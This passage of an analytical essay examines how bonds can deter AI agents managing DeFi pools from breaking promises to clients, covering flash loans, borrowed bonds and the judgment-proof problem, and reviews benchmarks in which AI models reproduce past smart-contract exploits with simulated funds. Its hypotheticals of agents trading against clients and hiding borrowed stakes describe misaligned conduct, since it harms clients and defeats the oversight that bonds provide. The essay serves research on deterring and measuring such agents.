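The $35,000 gain is more than twice what the contract held, and the extra $20,000 comes from traders who had bet that the token's price would rise. The framework would count only the $15,000, because it assumes token prices stay fixed. How large the short position can be depends little on how much the victim holds.

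*Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an essay by soniafpearson on requiring AI agents to hold capital, raises a similar problem. It notes that capital requirements apply only to what counts towards a balance sheet, and that many banks that seemed well capitalised before 2008 then made large losses on derivatives. Someone who holds an agent's bond can see the deposit but may know nothing about the agent's positions elsewhere, which is similar to the situation those banks' regulators were in.

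### Bonds, and bonds paid for with borrowed money

Suppose the agent manages the pool for a client and has promised not to trade against it. If it breaks the promise, it keeps the arbitrage profit but is certain to lose its bond. A bond larger than G then deters a purely self-interested agent.

If the agent has $1,000 besides its bond and time for only one purchase, a $500 bond is enough, because the agent would lose $500 to gain $198. If it can take a flash loan, it gains $995, which is $495 more than the bond it would lose.

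A bond also reduces the temptation for an agent without credit, because it ties up money. If the $500 comes out of the agent's $1,000, the agent has only $500 left to trade with, and the most it can gain from one purchase falls from $198 to $102. A flash loan cancels this effect, since the agent no longer needs its own money for the trade.

A $1,200 bond seems large enough even against a gain of $995. But suppose the agent put up $600 itself and borrowed the other $600 without recourse, so the lender can't pursue it if the bond is lost. Breaking the promise now costs the agent only $600 and leaves it $395 ahead, while the lender loses the other $600. If lenders without recourse supply a share s of the bond, the agent risks only the remainder, and the bond deters it only if

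bond > G ÷ (1 − s)

For a gain of $995, a bond that is half borrowed has to exceed $1,990, and one that is 90% borrowed has to exceed $9,950.

The client sees a $1,200 deposit whether or not the agent borrowed. A loan agreement made off the blockchain leaves no public record, so a rule that agents must post their own money would be hard to enforce. The client may also recover less than expected, since only $600 is left if the lender has the first claim on a forfeited bond.

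If defaulting on the lender would also cost the agent $900 in benefits from future loans, as in the earlier example of permanent exclusion, breaking the promise would cost it $1,500 in total, and the bond would again deter it from doing so. An agent that can return under a new name risks only its own $600.

Law and economics scholars call this weakness the judgment proof problem. Shavell's paper of that name (1986) showed that the threat of having to pay for harm deters people only up to the value of what they own. Somebody with $30,000 of assets will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000, because they can't pay more than $30,000 in either case.

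In Shavell's model, a party chooses how much care to take, at a cost of x, and more care lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)h. If the party's assets, y, are worth less than the harm and it cares only about its expected wealth, it minimises x + p(x)y instead, and so takes too little care, or none if its assets are small enough. An agent that borrowed half of its $1,200 bond is in the same position as a party with only $600 to lose.

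Shavell found the problem less severe under a negligence rule, where a party that takes proper care owes nothing for an accident. A bond that an agent forfeits only for breaking an agreement resembles this rule, so it can deter without covering all the harm. If a forbidden trade earned the agent $198 and cost the client $5,000, a $500 bond would be enough to deter it. But if the agent made the trade anyway, perhaps by mistake, the client would still be $4,500 short after receiving the bond.

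One remedy is to require everyone who takes part in a risky activity to own a minimum amount of assets, which is similar to requiring a bond. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may keep out parties with few assets. An honest agent with $1,000 can't post a $1,200 bond from its own money. If it is allowed to borrow the other $200, it can take part, but it has less reason to behave. soniafpearson notes a related difficulty with making agents post capital before they can register. Such an agent must already have earned money outside the system, unless someone lends it the capital.

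Shavell's work on insurance suggests when a borrowed bond might be acceptable. Liability insurance tends to make people more careful if the insurer can observe how careful they are, and less careful if it can't. A lender that finances half of a bond stands to lose $600, so it has a good reason to watch the agent and restrict what it can do. If it can, its supervision may make up for the agent's smaller stake. A lender that knows only the agent's wallet address can do little except charge more interest, which doesn't give the agent more reason to keep its promise because the interest is due either way.

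### Limits other than money

Assuming unlimited wealth may overstate the risk, because other limits may stop an agent well before it runs out of money. The arbitrage assumed the agent could sell any number of tokens at $121. Suppose instead that it has to sell them to a second pool, which holds 1,000 tokens and $121,000, so that each sale lowers the price there. The best trade then spends only $5,000 and gains $500, half as much as before. After the fee on a $4,000 flash loan, the gain is $498, so a $500 bond would be just large enough.

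Trading fees also reduce the gain. A 0.3% fee in the first pool would cut the original $1,000 to about $970. *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) finds a much stronger effect in a model where a trader moves an exchange's price to liquidate somebody else's loan. In that model, a larger trade always earns more if there are no trading fees, but with any fee, the trader's losses grow without limit as the trade approaches the largest possible size. A smaller trade may still be profitable, but beyond a certain point more credit doesn't help the trader.

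Sometimes the possible gain is too small to make an attack worthwhile. *Exploiting Liquidity Exhaustion Attacks in Intent-Based Cross-Chain Bridges* (2026) simulates attacks on services that move money between blockchains. Firms called solvers fill customers' orders on these services for a small margin, and the attacker tries to capture that business. On one service, Across, the attacker lost money in every configuration, even when it captured a huge volume, because the margins were so low. On another, Mayan Swift, raising the simulated margin from 0.381% to 1.129% made about 49% of attacks profitable. The most profitable tenth earned $852 or more, which is still modest.

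Competitors can take most of a gain that is open to everyone. If a rival spends $5,000 in the first pool before the agent arrives, only $238 of the original $1,000 gain is left. Rivals may also bid up the price of having their transaction go first. Bartoletti and Zunino don't subtract transaction fees, so their measure can be positive for a trade that would lose money. When the gain comes from breaking an agreement, however, the agent often has access that nobody else has, such as a client's key. No rival can take that gain first, so competition is a poor reason to reduce a bond.

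An agent also has to find the opportunity and use it well. The traders at bZx missed about half of the profit that a program later found in milliseconds, so their lack of skill is weak evidence of how agents would perform now. Tests that give AI models simulated money measure this skill directly, but the results can go out of date when the next model is released.

Other people may notice the attack in time to stop it. *Bottlenecked* (2026) reports that in the theft of KelpDAO's rsETH, the bridge released the tokens at 17:35 UTC and lenders began to freeze their markets at around 19:00. The paper argues that flash loans don't prove that an attacker could empty every account within reach before somebody intervened. That is correct for a theft that takes many transactions, but a single transaction is over before anyone can react. After that, others can only try to stop the thief from spending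 the money. Money that an agent can't withdraw or exchange shouldn't count towards G. Stablecoin issuers can freeze stolen funds, but they may act too late, so it would be unwise to rely on a freeze.

The unlimited-wealth figure can also be too low. Besides bets on other venues, the framework leaves out contracts that call each other in a circle, which a thief exploited in 2016 to take money from an investment fund called the DAO. It also leaves out attacks that freeze a contract's money without removing it. Such an attack may earn nothing by itself but could move a price the agent has bet on.

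For an act that fits into one transaction, the most sensible estimate assumes unlimited capital and lowers the resulting gain only where market data justify it. Pool balances and trading fees are public, so anyone can check how much a market could absorb. Skill and competition are much harder to measure, and misjudging either could leave the bond too small. For a slower act, the estimate should use the agent's own capital plus the credit it can keep until the act is complete.

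Using the higher figure requires honest agents to lock up more money. In the original arbitrage, a $1,000 bond would deter an agent with flash loans, and a $200 bond would deter one limited to a single purchase with its own $1,000. Locking up the extra $800 costs about $40 a year at 5% interest. If the $200 bond proves too small, the client loses $1,000 from the pool and receives $200 from the bond, a net loss of $800. The larger bond is therefore worth its cost if the smaller one has more than a 5% chance of failing in a given year.

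## SCONE-bench and its successors: the money a test gives an agent

How much of the largest possible gain an agent would take depends on its skill. Researchers measure that skill by letting AI models attack copies of real smart contracts with simulated money. Xiao, Killian and colleagues published one such test, SCONE-bench, in December 2025 after a project run by the AI company Anthropic and MATS, a research training programme. Every agent in the test starts with a million ether or a million BNB, the currency of Binance Smart Chain, so the results describe an agent that can get as much money as it needs. They are therefore not estimates of G, although they are reported in dollars.

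### How the test works

SCONE-bench contains 405 smart contracts on Ethereum, Binance Smart Chain and Base that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The incidents come from DefiHackLabs, a public archive of past attacks. Xiao and colleagues left out thefts that depended on a stolen key or on deceiving people.

For each task, the software makes a private copy of the blockchain from a chosen moment, so no real money can move. The agent receives the contract's code and some data about it, and has 60 minutes to find a fault and write a program that profits from it. The software then runs the program and checks whether the agent's balance of ether or BNB has risen by at least 0.1, a minimum that excludes trivial arbitrage. Xiao and colleagues convert the gain into dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack. Each model gets eight attempts at a contract, and the best one counts.

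Measuring the gain in ether or BNB makes the result more realistic. An agent that takes a large amount of an obscure token has to sell it at the price available in the copied markets, so a token that nobody would buy adds nothing to the score. The copy is less realistic in other ways, because it has no rivals who might take the money first and nobody who might freeze it.

### What a million ether is worth

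The dollar value of the starting balance depends on the date of the incident. *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) gives dollar values for individual gains, which imply a price for each date. At those prices, a million ether was worth about $1.3 billion in October 2022, $3.6 billion in June 2024 and $1.8 billion in April 2025. A million BNB was worth about $650 million in December 2024. For comparison, the most profitable version of the first bZx trade in 2020 needed about 3,900 ether.

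The balance works like an interest-free loan, since only the increase counts towards the score. SCONE-bench thus assumes that capital is no obstacle. This resembles the unlimited-wealth measure in the previous section, but it records what a particular agent took rather than the most that anyone could take.

As with that measure, flash loans make the assumption reasonable for attacks that fit into one transaction. But an agent can do more with this balance than with a flash loan, because the balance lasts for the whole task and doesn't depend on what lenders have available. On a small network, a million ether may be far more than anyone could borrow.

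### What the models took in 2025

Xiao and colleagues tested ten models, which together reproduced 207 of the 405 attacks (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated money. Some of the models may have seen these attacks in their training data, so the researchers also looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after that data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these contracts (about 56%) and took up to $4.6 million.

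Two of the 19 contracts supplied 92% of the $4.6 million. The other 17 yielded about $370,000 in total, or roughly $22,000 each. The average over all 19, about $242,000, would be a poor guide to the size of a bond because it is about ten times the yield of a typical contract and less than a tenth of what Opus 4.5 took from the largest.

All these contracts had known faults. Xiao and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known faults, to find out what an agent might earn by searching for new ones. Both agents found two new faults, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on every contract cost $3,476 in model fees, which would leave a profit of $218.

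The simulated balance doesn't cover the model fees. An agent working for itself would have to pay for the search before it knew whether there was anything to find, and it can't buy computing time with a flash loan. At the average of $1.22 per contract, $1,000 would have paid for about 820 of the 2,849 contracts. An agent that picked them at random would have had about an even chance of reaching at least one of the two faulty ones. For the search, monthly billing by the model's provider is more useful than any flash loan. The need for money up front is shrinking, because the amount of text a model had to process for a successful attack fell by about two-thirds between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, in just under six months.

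### Later scores

Models have improved a great deal since then. In May 2026, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues gave Anthropic's models 12 new tasks based on attacks reported after the models' training data ended (*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the general public, succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million. The paper reports no change to the starting balance.

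The $4.6 million and $35 million figures come from different contracts, and the later ones may have held more money, so the rise does not measure progress. Comparing models on the same 12 contracts is fairer. On that basis, Cheng and colleagues estimate that revenue has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. With so few contracts, however, success on one more large one can add millions of dollars to a model's total. Mythos Preview led mostly because it was the only model that succeeded on every task.

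Models released since May could outperform Mythos Preview on these 12 tasks only by taking more from each contract, and each contract holds a limited amount.

### Differences in skill with the same balance

On one SCONE-bench contract, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million. Both started with the same balance, so starting money does not explain the difference. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to Opus 4.5 searching more thoroughly for everything the fault allowed it to take. This contract accounts for nearly all of the $3.7 million that Opus 4.5 took from contracts exploited after its training data ended.

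Xiao and colleagues conclude that revenue depends mainly on how much money a contract holds, but their evidence is mostly indirect. Across 48 contracts that attackers exploited in 2025, revenue had almost no correlation with the complexity of the code or with how long the contract had been in use. This weakens those two explanations but doesn't confirm theirs. One of the two new faults supports their conclusion more directly. It was worth about $2,500 when the agents found it in October 2025, but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when the markets for the token involved held more money.

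The conclusion is plausible, but the starting balance may partly explain it. If every agent has more money than it can use, the contract's holdings are the only financial limit left, so revenue can be expected to follow them. If each agent had started with $1,000, revenue from any task that needed a large sum at once might have followed the agent's own capital instead. SCONE-bench can't show that capital is unimportant, because no agent in it was ever short of money.

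Credit is also of little use to an agent that can't work out what to do with it. *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* (Park and Gleason, April 2026) reports tests of an agent running GPT-5.4 on 20 past cases of price manipulation. The agent succeeded in 10 cases in the first run, but it had looked up records of the real attacks. Without those records it succeeded in 2. This rose to 14 when the agent was given guidance that Park and Gleason had drawn from the same 20 cases.

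Even when it failed, the agent had correctly identified the fault. In one case it knew where to get a flash loan but never worked out how to increase its leverage through repeated borrowing. In another it found the right approach but underestimated the profit and gave up. The agent also gave up sooner when it had to earn at least $10,000 to succeed than when it had to earn at least $100. In these cases credit was available, but the agent lacked skill or judgement. That may no longer be true of the best models, since Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 of its tasks a month later, though the tasks were different.

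### Where agents get their money in other tests

Gervais and Zhou first described an earlier system, A1, in July 2025. A1 gives an agent 100,000 ether or BNB and $20 million in stablecoins, explicitly so that it doesn't need flash loans. The agent must finish with at least as much of every token as it started with, and only the surplus counts. A1 reproduced 26 of 36 past attacks and took $9.33 million, 92% of it from a single incident.

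*EvoPoC* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) gives a language model a structured library of knowledge about past faults. The paper specifies no starting balance and treats flash loans as a source of capital. The system reproduced 85 of 88 attacks and took $116.2 million. One incident accounted for $63.8 million of this, more than the real attacker made from it.

The 85 successes combine the results of several models. OpenAI's o3 had the most successes of any single model, reproducing 79 attacks and taking $86.4 million. GPT-5.2 reproduced 76 but took more money, $111 million.

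Liang and colleagues also compared EvoPoC with A1 on 31 incidents, using o3 for both. A1 succeeded in 15 and took $8.8 million, while EvoPoC succeeded in 29 and took $75 million. This suggests that an agent may gain more from knowledge than from a large starting balance, at least where flash loans are available. But the single largest incident must account for much of the gap in dollars, because the other 87 in the full set yielded only $52.4 million. Liang and colleagues also do not state how much money EvoPoC's agents started with, and they may have had some, because the testing software can give an account any balance.

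In another experiment, Liang and colleagues removed only the library, and GPT-5 went from 69 successes to none. This is good evidence that the library matters. The same method would show whether capital matters, but they did not vary how much the agent had.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a benchmark built from 541 past attacks across nine blockchains. Its exploitation test uses 200 of them. The agent learns the type and location of the contract's fault in advance, so the test measures how well it can exploit a fault, not whether it can find one. The paper specifies no starting balance here either, but the instructions tell an agent that has made its first profit to "scale up capital to match the original incident".

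The score for each task is the agent's profit divided by the real attacker's, up to a maximum of 1. Because of this cap, the score doesn't measure whether more capital would have let an agent make more than the original attacker. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, had an average score of 43.7% and made $57.4 million in total, at a cost of $2.39 per task. With GPT-5.4, Codex scored almost the same, 43.3%, but made only $25.3 million.

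The CyberChainBench results also hint at how well agents can borrow. Huang and colleagues class 47% of the incidents as medium difficulty, and these typically require flash loans. On the exploitation tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 50.5% at medium difficulty and 39.8% at easy, and Opus 4.7 also did better at medium, although Huang and colleagues write that all models did worse as difficulty increased. Arranging a flash loan was apparently not much of an obstacle for the strongest models. The evidence is weak, since a language model assigned the difficulty levels and the tasks differ in many other ways.

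The agents' progress within a task suggests that money matters most once an agent has found a method that works. An agent typically made nothing for a long time, then a small profit from a trial run, and then the full amount within a few more steps by using the same method on a larger scale. An agent without credit might complete the trial run but be unable to go further.

| Test | Tasks | Money the agent can use | Result |
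|---|---|---|---|
| A1, July 2025 | 36 | 100,000 ether or BNB, plus $20 million in stablecoins | 26 reproduced, $9.33 million |
| SCONE-bench, December 2025 | 405 | 1,000,000 ether or BNB | 207 reproduced, $550.1 million |
| SCONE-bench update, May 2026 | 12 | No change reported | 12 reproduced, $35 million |
| EvoPoC, May 2026 | 88 | Flash loans; no starting balance specified | 85 reproduced, $116.2 million |
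| CyberChainBench, June 2026 | 200 | No starting balance specified; agents told to match the original attack | Average score of 43.7%, $57.4 million |

The dollar totals can't rank these systems, because each test uses a different set of contracts.

### A test that would isolate the effect of credit

A researcher could measure what credit adds by giving the same models the same tasks under three conditions. In the first, the agent has $1,000 and can't borrow. In the second, it has $1,000 and can take flash loans. In the third, it has a million ether, as in SCONE-bench.

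The difference between the first two results would show how much more the agent earns with flash loans, and the difference between the last two would show how much it still misses because of fees, lenders' limited funds or its own failure to arrange a loan. In the earlier arbitrage example, an agent that could make only one purchase would earn $198, $995 and $1,000 under the three conditions, so flash loans would provide nearly all the benefit of unlimited money.

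Real agents might do worse with flash loans than that example suggests, because they have to write the contract that takes out the loan and repays it. A fourth condition, with a ready-made flash-loan tool, would help researchers tell whether an agent failed because it lacked skill or because it lacked credit.

SCONE-bench's minimum profit of 0.1 ether would need to change. If ether costs $3,000, that minimum is $300, so the $198 gain would count as a failure. The new minimum should be the same under every condition, since Park and Gleason found that the minimum affects how soon an agent gives up.

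Comparing total revenue could also mislead. If one or two contracts supply most of the money, an agent that misses the largest by chance when given less money will seem to have been limited by its capital. Running each task several times and comparing the results contract by contract would be better. More money never lowers the largest possible gain, so if agents with $1,000 regularly took more than agents with a million ether, the cause would have to be chance or the agents' own behaviour.

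The choice of tasks also affects the comparison, because some faults require almost no money to exploit and would give the same results under all three conditions. Huang and colleagues note that nearly all their cases fit into a single transaction, because DefiHackLabs reproduces each attack that way. SCONE-bench and EvoPoC use the same archive. On these tasks, flash loans are likely to look almost as good as unlimited money. Measuring the effect of a card, a bank loan or a loan against collateral would require tasks that take hours or days.

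Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. SCONE-bench starts an agent with ten times as much ether or BNB as A1 does, but the two tests also differ in their tasks and models, so comparing their results can't show the effect of money. Anthropic released SCONE-bench's software and data in May 2026, so other researchers could now run the test with different balances. Running 200 tasks eight times under each of the three conditions would cost about $11,500 at $2.39 per task, which is what GPT-5.5 cost in CyberChainBench.
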